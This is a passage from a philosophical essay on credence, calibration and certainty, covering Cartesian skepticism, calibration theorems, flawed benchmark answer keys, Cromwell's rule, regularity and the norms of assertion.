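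He has a better reply to a skeptic who rejects all such estimates. If nobody can say how probable a belief is, it doesn't follow that the belief is improbable. The skeptic could then conclude only that people can't tell whether their beliefs are justified, which is weaker than concluding that the beliefs are unjustified.

Another approach is to favor simpler hypotheses. The simplest has no demon, but there is no most complex one, because a second demon could be deceiving the first, a third deceiving the second, and so on. The credences in all these hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so they must eventually shrink as the number of demons grows. If they shrink with each added demon, the hypothesis with no demon gets the highest credence.

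The ordinary world's share of the credence depends on how fast credence shrinks as demons are added. Suppose each extra demon multiplies the credence by a fixed fraction r. The world without demons then gets 1 − r. If r is 0.001, it gets 0.999, the colleague's figure. If r is 0.9, it gets only 0.1, which still makes it the most likely single hypothesis, but the deceptions together are nine times as likely. The colleague can't raise this figure by pointing out that a complicated hypothesis comes in more versions than a simple one, because that lowers the credence of each version without changing the total for deception. Simplicity gives the colleague a reason to prefer the ordinary world to any particular deception, but it doesn't justify confidence as high as 99.9 percent.

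Shogenji thinks that arguing about the relative priors of N and D misses the skeptic's point. As Schupbach (2018) explains in a review of Shogenji's book, the skeptic recommends believing only "N or D", which is always at least as probable as N, rather than D itself. A Bayesian could answer that N is also probable enough to accept, if the threshold is, say, 95 percent. Shogenji objects that such thresholds lead to absurd conclusions. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent probability of losing. Someone who therefore accepts that tickets 2 to 100 will each lose can deduce that ticket 1 will win.

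He therefore proposes to judge hypotheses by how informative they are as well as how probable. But he finds that even by this standard, the case for "N or D" defeats the case for N, and that the same reasoning would stop people from concluding that bread will continue to be nourishing. He eventually solves this by screening hypotheses before comparing them, using statistical methods that penalize a model for each number adjusted to fit the data.

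Shogenji's example is a slot machine that shows green or blue, and shows green in nine of ten presses. A simple model has one adjustable number, the chance of green, which the data set at 0.9. A skeptic about induction suggests that the chance was 0.9 for the first ten presses and is zero from now on. Shogenji excludes this suggestion because a model with an adjustable changeover point is more complex, and ten presses don't provide the data to set that point. Likewise, a Cartesian skeptic has to add an account of how the deception works. Schupbach replies that the skeptic can propose a model with the change after the tenth press already built in, which has only one adjustable number, like the simple model. Shogenji bans models whose fixed numbers were chosen after seeing the data, but Schupbach points out that how someone came up with a model doesn't affect whether it is true.

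Schupbach's objection seems right about the screening method. A Bayesian can still say that a change after exactly ten presses is one of a great many possible changes and deserves a small share of the prior, as Huemer says of the detailed vat story, but that is another judgment about priors. The colleague avoids one part of Shogenji's problem, since she doesn't have to accept N or anything else outright. She can give "N or D" a credence of 1 and N a credence of 0.999, but she still needs some basis for the 0.999.

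### What a coherent forecaster expects of herself

Perhaps a good track record could replace a justified prior. If nine in ten of the colleague's 90 percent claims keep turning out true, how she arrived at them may not matter. A theorem Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) looks promising here because it connects calibration to coherence, which means conforming to the laws of probability.

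Dawid imagines a forecaster who starts with probabilities for every possible course of events. Each evening she states the probability of rain for the next day, given everything she has learned so far, and an examiner decides whether to include that day in a test of her forecasts. If the examiner never stops choosing days, she must give a probability of 1 to the claim that the gap between her average forecast for the chosen days and the share of them on which it rains will shrink to zero. For instance, if the examiner chooses the days for which she forecasts about a 30 percent chance of rain, she must be sure that it will rain on about 30 percent of them in the long run.

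The proof rests on the fact that she never expects to be wrong in a particular direction. On each chosen day, take the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus her forecast. By her own lights, the expected value of this gap is zero, whatever has happened before. Now divide the gap on the nth chosen day by n and keep a running total. The variance of a single gap is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

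1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = π²/24, or about 0.41,

where π is now the circle constant. A running total that has no expected drift and limited variance settles down to some value with probability 1. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the gaps goes to zero. The examiner has to choose in advance because she could otherwise wait and select only the dry days.

A coherent forecaster can expect to be calibrated and be wrong. In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is coherent and fully expects to be calibrated, but she will soon turn out to be wrong. Similarly, a coherent person trapped in an illusion will expect her forecasts to match the facts.

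Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature she thinks the next day has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and 80 percent of the days turn out warmer. She ought to suspect that her forecasts are too low. But if she was coherent and her forecasts already took the earlier results into account, she can't correct them again for those results. She gave zero probability to being miscalibrated forever, although no realistic forecaster is that sure of herself. So even a person who never reports more than 90 percent about the weather is committed to complete certainty about her own long-run record. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their probabilities as provisional and replace them when they fail badly, even if doing so is incoherent. Kadane was less troubled, because nobody could list in advance every event that might affect her forecasts,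 and no finite run of bad results settles what happens in the long run.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid wondered whether some set of starting probabilities would be calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that none would. For any fixed forecasting rule, the real chance of rain could depend on the forecast in a way that makes the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, then it rains on every day with a forecast of 30 percent, rather than on 30 percent of those days.

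The deceiver's apparent victory depends on knowing the forecast in advance. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) prove that a forecaster who can randomize can get her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever sequence of events nature picks, even if she knows nothing about the events she is forecasting.

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) explain how this is possible. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that today's errors tend to cancel her past ones. Suppose she uses only multiples of 10 percent. Of the days when she said 40 percent, 6 more have been rainy than that forecast implied, and of the days when she said 50 percent, 3 fewer have been. She now says 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3.

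The sum of her squared errors is now 6² + 3² = 45. If it rains, either the 40 percent error grows to 6.6 or the 50 percent error shrinks to 2.5, and the expected sum is about 45.7. If it stays dry, either the 40 percent error shrinks to 5.6 or the 50 percent error grows to 3.5, and the expected sum is about 45.6. The weather therefore hardly affects the expected sum. If she had definitely said 40 percent, rain would have raised the sum to about 52.6. She can always find a suitable pair of neighboring numbers or a number with no error, because it can't rain too rarely on days when she says 0 percent or too often on days when she says 100. Over time her errors become small compared with the number of days, apart from a remainder due to the spacing between the numbers she uses.

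Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is repairing her record rather than predicting the weather. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys similar results about people who know only the test they have to pass. If a person who knows nothing can be sure of good calibration, then good calibration can't show that someone knows what the world is like. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead, because it also rewards resolution. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a different kind of test, which a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will probably pass but an ignorant one can't be sure of passing by randomizing.

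Guaranteed calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper score, which excludes the logarithmic score. They also show that someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile could, in the long run, have gained almost nothing by responding differently to any of the forecasts. Even if an adversary chooses the weather, this holds for any decision with bounded stakes.

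Becoming calibrated may take a long time, though. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the guaranteed error generally shrinks no faster than the square root of the number of days grows, so a tenfold improvement takes at least a hundred times as many days. The enemy also has to be less powerful than Descartes's demon. In their game, nature knows the probability that the forecaster will choose each number, but must settle the weather before seeing her choice. A demon who could read her choice in advance would win, just as he would against a fixed rule.

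The forecaster could defend herself by accepting a looser test. Gupta and Ramdas let her give two neighboring numbers, such as 40 and 50 percent, and judge her by the higher one if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. She can then guarantee calibration without randomizing, even against an adversary who sees both numbers before choosing the weather. Foster and Hart get a similar guarantee by pooling days with nearby forecasts.

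But the game also assumes that nature truthfully reveals after each round whether it rained, and this step matters most to the skeptic. The theorems hold even if nature chooses the weather to defeat the forecaster, as long as it reports that weather truthfully. Dawid's forecaster likewise learns each outcome the next day. A deceiver who controls what she sees doesn't need to outguess her forecasts, because he can show her rain on a dry day.

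### Who checks the answer key?

A calibration test compares stated confidence with a record of what was true, and it assumes the record is correct. The skeptic can therefore grant that a colleague's 90 percent claims match the record nine times in ten, and still ask why anyone should trust the record. People who test language models face a milder version of this problem. They often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the key may contain mistakes.

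Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an answer key that is wrong on 60 of them. Model A assigns 95 percent confidence to every answer and is actually right on 950. If its mistakes are independent of the key's, it will agree with the key on about 896 questions (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896). Model B also assigns 95 percent confidence to every answer. It agrees with the key on 950 questions, including all 60 that the key gets wrong, perhaps because the key was in its training data, so it is right on only 890.

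| | Stated confidence | Right according to the key | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 89.6% | 95% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 89% |

The test makes the calibrated model look overconfident and the overconfident one look calibrated. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it uses the same answer key. More questions of the same quality wouldn't help either, because they would only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

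The testers can ask a specialist to work through the questions again without seeing the key, and correct the key where it is wrong. The specialist may make mistakes too, but this need not start a ruinous series of doubts like the one Hume feared. If three specialists each have a 6 percent chance of getting a question wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,600. With ten specialists, the chance that all are wrong is less than one in a trillion.

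The skeptic denies that the checks are independent, because a deceiver who can corrupt one can corrupt them all in the same way. If the testers give such a deceiver a credence of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all the specialists are wrong stays at about 1 in 1,000 however many of them agree, so the testers' confidence again stops at the colleague's ceiling of 99.9 percent. Checking can remove ordinary errors from an answer key because they show up as disagreements, but a perfect deception produces none.

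The colleague could make a safer claim, that she is 90 percent confident the calendar, the minutes and everyone's memories will agree on Tuesday. A record can test that claim even if a demon wrote the record, and most of her practical plans depend only on such agreement. But her original claim was about a meeting, and she presumably cares whether the other people in it exist.

Calibration can't settle what prior probability someone should give to the hypothesis that everything is a deception. If one person gives it a credence of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, but they make the same forecasts about what they will see and what the records will show, their scores on those forecasts will always be identical. An examiner could also score them on the hypothesis itself, count it as false and call the first person the better forecaster, but the examiner would first need a way to find out that it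 is false.

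## Should anyone ever report 100 percent?

Someone who gives any credence to a deceiving demon has to stay below 100 percent on everything the demon could fake. But most people who hesitate to say "100 percent" do so because they remember being wrong about things they felt sure of, as people and language models both sometimes are. Some statisticians have turned this hesitation into a rule, although credences of 1 are common in the ordinary mathematics of probability.

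### Why a credence of 1 is hard to undo

*Cromwell's Law*, from Understanding Uncertainty, states that nobody should give an event a probability of 1 unless logic shows that it is true, or a probability of 0 unless logic shows that it is false. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley suggests in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable".

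The main argument for Cromwell's rule comes from conditionalization. If someone's credence in H is 1, she gives no credence to any possibility in which H is false. For any evidence E with a probability above zero, P(H and E) is then the same as P(E), so

P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E) = 1.

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule will keep a credence of 1 or 0 whatever she learns. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose one person gives this a credence of one in a million, and astronauts then bring back samples of cheese. If she thinks this is 100 million times as likely on a cheese moon as on a rocky one, her odds rise to about 100 to 1 in favor of cheese. Someone who started at zero will stay at zero and look for another explanation. If she had also given zero probability to the astronauts bringing back cheese, she would have to divide by zero to apply the rule,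 so it would give her no guidance.

People do change their minds about things they were certain of. The argument shows only that they can't be following this rule when they do.

Writing credences as odds also shows why it is hard to reach 1 from below. A credence of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, 0.9999 is odds of 9,999 to 1, and 1 would be infinite odds. Suppose someone starts at even odds and gets ten independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is true. Her odds rise to 10 billion to 1, which is still finite. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that a person who wasn't infinitely certain of a fact before making any observations won't become so after a finite number of them.

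Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2006), in *Probability all the Way Up*, allow one exception, for data that logically exclude every alternative. Suppose the colleague knows that a box contains either a red ball or a green one, and she opens it and sees a red ball. If the ball were green, the chance of finding a red one would be zero, so her odds on red become infinite in one step. But this works only if she is certain that the ball she saw was red and that nobody had put a different ball in the box. If she has a slight doubt about the light, she needs Jeffrey's rule, and her credence stays below 1. Excluding the alternatives therefore makes her certain only if she is already certain of the data and the background assumptions, and that certainty needs another source.

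### What a false 100 percent costs

A reporter who is less than certain also has to consider her score. Suppose a claim has a 0.95 chance of being true. Under the Brier score, reporting q instead of 0.95 raises her expected penalty by (q − 0.95)², so reporting 100 percent raises it by only 0.0025. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 100 percent makes her expected penalty infinite, because the penalty is infinite if the claim is false, and there is a 5 percent chance of that.

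| Report, when the chance is 0.95 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 0.999 | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0500 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a person who has already exaggerated her confidence to 99.9 percent adds almost nothing to her penalty by reporting 100, but under the logarithmic score, reporting 100 percent confidence in a false claim even once makes her average penalty infinite, however good her other reports are. This can also happen to a language model, because its stated confidence can reach 100 percent even though its token probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1.

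Scorers can avoid infinite averages by treating 100 percent as some lower number, but the logarithmic score doesn't determine which number to use. The choice changes the penalty for a false 100 percent, which is about 4.6 if they count the report as 99 percent, 6.9 if they count it as 99.9 percent, and 13.8 if they count it as 99.9999 percent.

If Levinstein is right, the choice between the two scores depends on what listeners will do with the reports, and the logarithmic score suits listeners who care about small differences near 0 and 1, as buyers of insurance do. Even an infinite penalty won't deter someone like Fred from reporting 100 percent, because he is certain about vaccines and expects never to incur it.

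### The chance that the argument is wrong

A person can decide how close to 100 percent to go by asking how likely her reasoning is to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the number assumes the report's own argument is sound. Let C be the catastrophe and S the claim that the argument is sound. By the rule of total probability, the reader's credence should be

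P(C) = P(C|S)P(S) + P(C|¬S)P(¬S),

but the report gives her only P(C|S).

Suppose the reader gives the argument only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose she also thinks that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. So although the report seems to justify 99.9999999 percent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, she should stop at about 99.9999 percent. Her answer would have been nearly the same if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, because P(C|S) = 0 still leaves the second half at one in a million.

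People sometimes take this to mean that nobody can be more confident in a conclusion than in the argument for it. But the reader is 99.9 percent confident in the argument and 99.9999 percent confident in its conclusion. What limits her is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that its conclusion is false if it is flawed. For a conclusion H,

P(H) ≤ 1 − P(¬S) × P(¬H|¬S).

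If a clerk adds up a long column of figures and makes one slip, the total will almost certainly be wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip therefore limits her confidence in the total to about 99.9 percent. The reader of the catastrophe report can be more confident than that because she has other reasons to think that catastrophes are rare.

The correction hardly matters for moderate confidence. If the colleague's reasons support 90 percent, and there is a one in a thousand chance that they are no better than a coin toss, her credence should be 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.8996. Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw can generally make an estimate too high as easily as too low, but a probability of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. Likewise, doubts about an argument for near certainty can lower the number a lot but can hardly raise it.

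Ord and colleagues use several kinds of records to estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers in one large database, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, where a slip can kill someone, roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful than that, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

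They also divide the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that its calculations are correct. If these are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98, the argument has about a 97 percent chance of being sound. The last figure is roughly the chance of doing 20 simple calculations without a mistake. Some mistakes do no harm, however. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying, but this doesn't mean that 11 percent of the papers' conclusions are false.

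The physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in connection with the risks of particle physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when an estimate is that low, the chance that the estimate is wrong will be much greater than the estimated probability. A second, independent argument helps, because both would have to fail. But if each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if all of them are flawed, it would take thirteen independent arguments to get the risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Thirteen arguments that share no theory, data or habits of thought are hard to find. Mangano's number may be exactly right given the theory and still be much too small for anyone to adopt as a credence.

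### Evidence, knowledge and probability 1

Cromwell's rule conflicts with how most Bayesians treat evidence. When someone conditionalizes on evidence E, her credence in E goes to 1 and her credence in its denial goes to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that this violates regularity, the principle that only impossibilities get credence 0 and only necessities get credence 1. A forecaster who conditionalizes on a rain gauge's reading could never learn from later evidence that she had misread it.

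Defenders of regularity can replace conditionalization with Jeffrey's rule, which lets evidence stay uncertain. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed an alternative in 2000. He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, so whatever she knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence. But he thinks it can lose that probability, because new evidence can destroy her knowledge of it and so remove it from her evidence.

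Suppose the colleague knows from the agenda that the meeting is on Tuesday. On Williamson's view, Tuesday now has a probability of 1 for her. The secretary then tells her that several dates on the agenda were misprints. Even if Tuesday is correct, she no longer knows that it is, so she has to work out its probability again from what she still knows, which is what the agenda and the secretary said. The answer might be 0.6. She reaches it by applying her remaining evidence to the probabilities she would have had without the lost knowledge, because conditionalizing on the secretary's remark from a credence of 1 would have left her at 1.

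Williamson doubts that any empirical claim could be certain for everyone and for all time, as ordinary conditionalization requires of evidence. Baron Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that this distinguishes probability 1 only from lasting certainty. While the colleague knows that the meeting is on Tuesday, she still has a kind of certainty about it, even if the secretary is about to undermine that certainty.

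This is a good answer to the complaint that a probability of 1 can never come down, but it doesn't show that the colleague should report 100 percent whenever she thinks she knows something. People can't always tell knowledge from a confident mistake. If she is right about 95 percent of what she thinks she knows, a scorer will treat her reports of 100 percent like anyone else's, and she would score better by reporting 95. Williamson's probabilities describe how strongly her evidence supports a claim, and she may be wrong about what her evidence is.

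### When there are infinitely many possibilities

Regularity is also hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states it as the principle that anything possible has a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who doesn't know how biased a coin is and spreads her credence evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. Her credence is 0.2 that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.02 that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51. As the interval shrinks to a single point, her credence shrinks to zero. She therefore has a credence of 1 that the coin isn't exactly fair, although it might be. The same is true of every other exact value, so she gives zero credence to the coin's actual bias, whatever it is.

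John Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that a person who violates regularity will find acceptable a bet that she can't win but might lose. For instance, if she gives zero probability to a coin being exactly fair, she would see nothing wrong with agreeing to pay $100 if it is and get nothing if it isn't. This seems a mild fault, since she thinks she has no chance of losing, and it is hard to find anything incoherent in her opinions about the coin.

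The philosopher David Lewis wanted to keep regularity by giving exact fairness an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Williamson's *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* describes a case where infinitesimals don't help. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and x is the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and all the later tosses must land heads too. The later tosses form an endless series exactly like the whole one, so the probability that they all land heads is also x. Hence x = x/2, which only zero satisfies. An infinitesimal x fails because half of it is smaller than x.

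A defender of regularity can deny that the two series have the same probability, since the later tosses could all land heads after a first toss of tails. But then two series of tosses that differ only in when they start would have different chances of landing all heads. A fair spinner raises a similar problem without requiring endless time. Suppose we mark a point at the top of the dial, a second point one radian further around, a third one radian beyond that, and so on forever. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians equals a whole number of full turns. If we turn the whole pattern one radian in the same direction, each mark lands where the next one was, so the new pattern is the old one without the point at the top. If the spinner is fair, turning the pattern can't change the probability of landing on it, so the point at the top must have a probability of exactly zero.

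Anyone who gives up regularity needs another way to distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones, since both can have a credence of zero. The person with the coin can still say that heads would have a probability of 0.5 if the coin were fair, but can't sensibly say how likely heads would be if a contradiction were true. De Finetti, Hájek and Kenny Easwaran suggested ranking events using such conditional credences, along with facts about which events include which others. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, argues that their proposals rank possible events above impossible ones but give wrong results in other cases. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that ordinary numerical credences are incompatible with three other plausible claims about how a rational person compares events, so we must reject at least one of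 the four.

Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice. For the cases that do, he recommends choosing ordinary probabilities that keep enough regularity for the purpose. With the biased coin, for example, someone who takes exact fairness seriously can give it a credence of 0.1 and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the other possible biases. If she then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her credence that the coin is exactly fair rises to about 0.74, whereas it would have stayed at zero if she had started there.

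The infinite cases show that regularity can't be a universal law, and that a probability of 1 doesn't guarantee truth. But they give the colleague no reason to report 100 percent about a meeting, because the week has only seven days and she can give each of them some credence.

### Logic and checked proofs

Cromwell's rule makes an exception for logical truths, and standard probability theory requires one. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and credences in all the possibilities must add up to 1, so every logical truth gets a credence of 1. Some people would extend the rule to logic because they could be wrong about a proof as easily as about an everyday fact. They would have to drop or revise the requirement that the credences add up to 1.

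Suppose someone says she is 99.99 percent sure that 53 is prime. One way to challenge her is to ask whether she could make 10,000 equally secure statements and be wrong only once. She might do well with 7, 11 and 13, then grow careless and agree that 51 is prime, although it is 3 × 17. That mistake would show only that she was careless about 51, since she can give a short proof that 53 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root, the square root of 53 is less than 8, and none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 53. The challenge is a useful warning against casually claiming such high confidence, but a person can have excellent grounds for one statement without having the time or attention to produce 9,999 more like it.

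Someone who has worked out that 53 is prime might still have misremembered the rule about square roots. An ideal reasoner would assign a credence of 1 to the claim that 53 is prime, since it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A human being has to allow for her own mistakes, especially in long proofs. A proof that runs to hundreds of pages might be sound at every step, yet a reader who has checked it once could reasonably be less sure of it than of where she parked her car.

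Proof checkers remove most of this doubt. These programs test whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Fatigue doesn't affect them, however long the proof is. The program or the machine could still be faulty, or the formal statement might not mean quite what its readers think. Ord and colleagues mention a bug that went unnoticed for nine years in a standard Java search routine, and an arithmetic error in several million Intel processors. But people can reduce these risks by running the same proof through separately written checkers on different machines, and by reading the theorem's statement, which is far easier to read than its proof.

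Reporting 100 percent for a theorem that has passed such checks doesn't mislead anyone, because the remaining doubt is too small to register on any ordinary confidence scale. If that doubt is one in a million, rounding up to 100 percent adds a millionth of a millionth to the expected Brier score.

### When rounding does no harm

The colleague may have a similar reason to round up in daily life. Suppose she has confirmed Tuesday with three people, and her credence is now 0.997. If everyone in the office reports whole percentages, "100 percent" is the nearest figure, and listeners can take it to mean 99.5 percent or higher. A listener who relies on it to buy a $200 nonrefundable ticket has an expected loss of 60 cents.

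The same rounding would be reckless if a false claim would cost a billion dollars, since a 0.3 percent chance of error would then mean an expected loss of $3 million. Rounding also hides the risk that builds up over a long chain of claims. Multiplying 1,000 reports of "100 percent" gives 100 percent, even if the unrounded credences were each 99.9 percent and their product was about 37 percent. If a scorer uses the logarithmic score without a cap, the colleague shouldn't round up.

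Rounding her report is also much safer than rounding her credence. She can say "100 percent" to the person buying the ticket while privately keeping her 0.3 percent doubt. If she arrives on Tuesday and finds the room empty, she can then wonder whether she has the wrong day.

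## What does certainty do that a number does not?

If the colleague privately has a 0.3 percent doubt, she can still say "The meeting is on Tuesday" without mentioning the number. Her listeners will repeat the claim, plan around it and stop asking about it. Defenders of certainty think unqualified statements like hers depend on something no credence below 1 can provide, and some think the same of premises, settled questions and verdicts. Their opponents think a credence is enough in all these cases when combined with a rule for acting on it.

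### Flat statements

Stanley explained the oddity of "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" by saying that people who assert something present themselves as certain of it. Beddor, in *Certainty in Action*, and Esben Petersen have both defended norms along these lines. On Beddor's version, a person may assert something if and only if it is epistemically certain for her by the standards of her context. Nobody can then properly say, "The show starts at 8, but it's not certain that it does," because both halves would have to be certain for the speaker. If the first half is certain, the second is false, and on Beddor's account nothing false is certain. Someone with excellent but misleading evidence also breaks the norm when she asserts a falsehood, though Beddor thinks we needn't blame her.

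Timothy Williamson and many others hold instead that people should assert only what they know. This rule explains why "The show starts at 8, but I don't know that it does" sounds wrong. Beddor argues that the rule doesn't explain why the sentence about certainty sounds wrong, because people can know things that aren't certain. Williamson could reply that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence, and that epistemic certainty requires nothing more. The rule would then exclude both sentences. But people also say, without seeming to contradict themselves, that they know something "with near certainty", which is hard to explain if knowing something makes it certain.

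The experimental philosopher John Turri reported in 2016 that people's judgments fit the knowledge norm better than the certainty norm. His participants were much more willing to let a speaker assert something that wasn't certain than something she didn't know. This is evidence against the certainty norm as an account of ordinary practice, though it doesn't explain why the sentence about the show sounds odd.

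A high credence doesn't seem to be enough to justify a flat statement. If any credence above 0.95 were enough, someone 99 percent confident that it's raining could say, "It's raining, but there's a 1 percent chance that it isn't." She is sure of the second half, so her credence in the whole sentence is 0.99, yet the sentence sounds wrong. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because people also hesitate to tell the owner of a lottery ticket "You won't win" when the chance of losing is 99.9999 percent.

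The colleague could avoid the problem by giving a number every time. Her listeners would learn more, since they can't tell from "It's on Tuesday" whether her doubt is 0.3 percent or 5 percent. But they would lose a commitment, because if the meeting turns out to be on Wednesday, she has to take back "It's on Tuesday" but can stand by "90 percent". A listener who wants her to answer for the claim therefore has a reason to ask for the flat statement.

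### Premises

Beddor's main argument is about practical reasoning. Suppose a shopper thinks she should stop by a store if it is open. She might decide to go based on the premise that it is open, or on the premise that it is 99.99 percent likely to be open. Beddor thinks these are different pieces of reasoning, and that someone with any doubt about whether the store is open is relying only on the claim about likelihood. Beddor concludes that relying on a claim requires psychological certainty, and that a person may rely on it only if it is epistemically certain for her.

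The usual alternative is that people may rely on whatever they know. Baron Reed's example of Hugo challenges this view. Hugo knows a lot of Roman history, and a researcher asks him whether Caesar was born in 100 BC. The researcher will give him a jellybean for a right answer, a painful shock for a wrong one and nothing for staying silent. Hugo knows the answer but isn't absolutely sure of it, and staying silent seems sensible. Beddor's explanation is that the shock raises the standard for certainty, so Hugo can't take the date for granted.

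A credence explains Hugo's silence more simply. Suppose the shock is as bad as 99 jellybeans are good. If his credence in his answer is p, he expects to gain p − 99(1 − p) jellybeans by speaking, which is positive only if p is above 0.99. If his credence is 98 percent, he should stay silent, whether or not he knows the date.

Beddor also discusses a low-stakes case adapted from Blake Roeber. A researcher offers a keychain to anyone who can pick a true claim from at least half of 100 pairs. One pair is "Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*". Even someone who knows who wrote the book should pick the longer claim. Beddor says comparing the two raises the standard for certainty until the shorter one fails it. But anyone with a credence of 0.9999 in the shorter claim and 1 in the longer one has a reason to pick the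 longer one even if the standard stays the same.

People also criticize each other for acting without certainty. Beddor imagines someone rebuking a doctor for using a needle that wasn't certain to be sterile. A number can support the same criticism. A 2 percent chance that the needle was dirty is a good reason not to use it, even though the same chance of rain is a poor reason to cancel a picnic.

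So people can use credences to decide what to do in these cases, but credences don't limit how many possibilities they have to consider. If a plan depends on 20 yes-or-no matters, there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible combinations, and in principle each one needs a probability. Someone who takes 17 of them for granted has only eight combinations left. Even the calculation about Hugo depended on taking for granted that the researcher would keep her word.

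Perhaps graded confidence can also explain when it is safe to take something for granted. One suggestion is that a person may do so whenever treating the claim as certain wouldn't change what she should do. Beddor objects with the example of Mindy, whose credence that it will snow is 0.01. She can take a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should take the bet, and being certain of snow wouldn't change that, but she shouldn't assume that it will snow.

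We could also require the claim to be very probable. That deals with Mindy's case, but claims that are safe to assume one at a time may not be safe to assume together. Suppose a trip needs two independent connections, each 95 percent likely to work, and is worth making only if the chance that both work is above 97 percent. That chance is about 90 percent, so the traveler should stay at home. If she took only one connection for granted, she would put the chance at 95 percent and still stay at home. If she took both for granted, she would put it at 100 percent and leave.

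Certainty of Beddor's kind avoids this, because two claims that are certain in the same context are certain together. But it is easy to lose. If the shopper asks herself on the way whether the store might have closed early, she can no longer take for granted that it is open. Beddor says that she can usually keep driving because the store is still very likely open, or phone ahead if the difference between certain and very likely matters. This is sensible, but someone who had used probabilities from the start would have made the same decision, which supports Reed's doubt about whether such certainty is worth having.

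### Settled questions

Certainty is also supposed to settle a question so that people can stop looking into it. Mere belief doesn't do this. Beddor notes that it sounds natural to say, "I believe the flight leaves from Terminal A, but we should check." The sentence would sound strange with "I'm certain" in place of "I believe."

A credence can determine when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a traveler plans to buy a $200 nonrefundable ticket for a meeting she believes is on Tuesday, and the ticket is worthless if the meeting is on another day. If she is 90 percent confident in the date, her expected loss is $20, so she should pay up to $20 for a conclusive check. At 99.7 percent, the check is worth only 60 cents, and she can stop if checking would take more than 60 cents' worth of effort.

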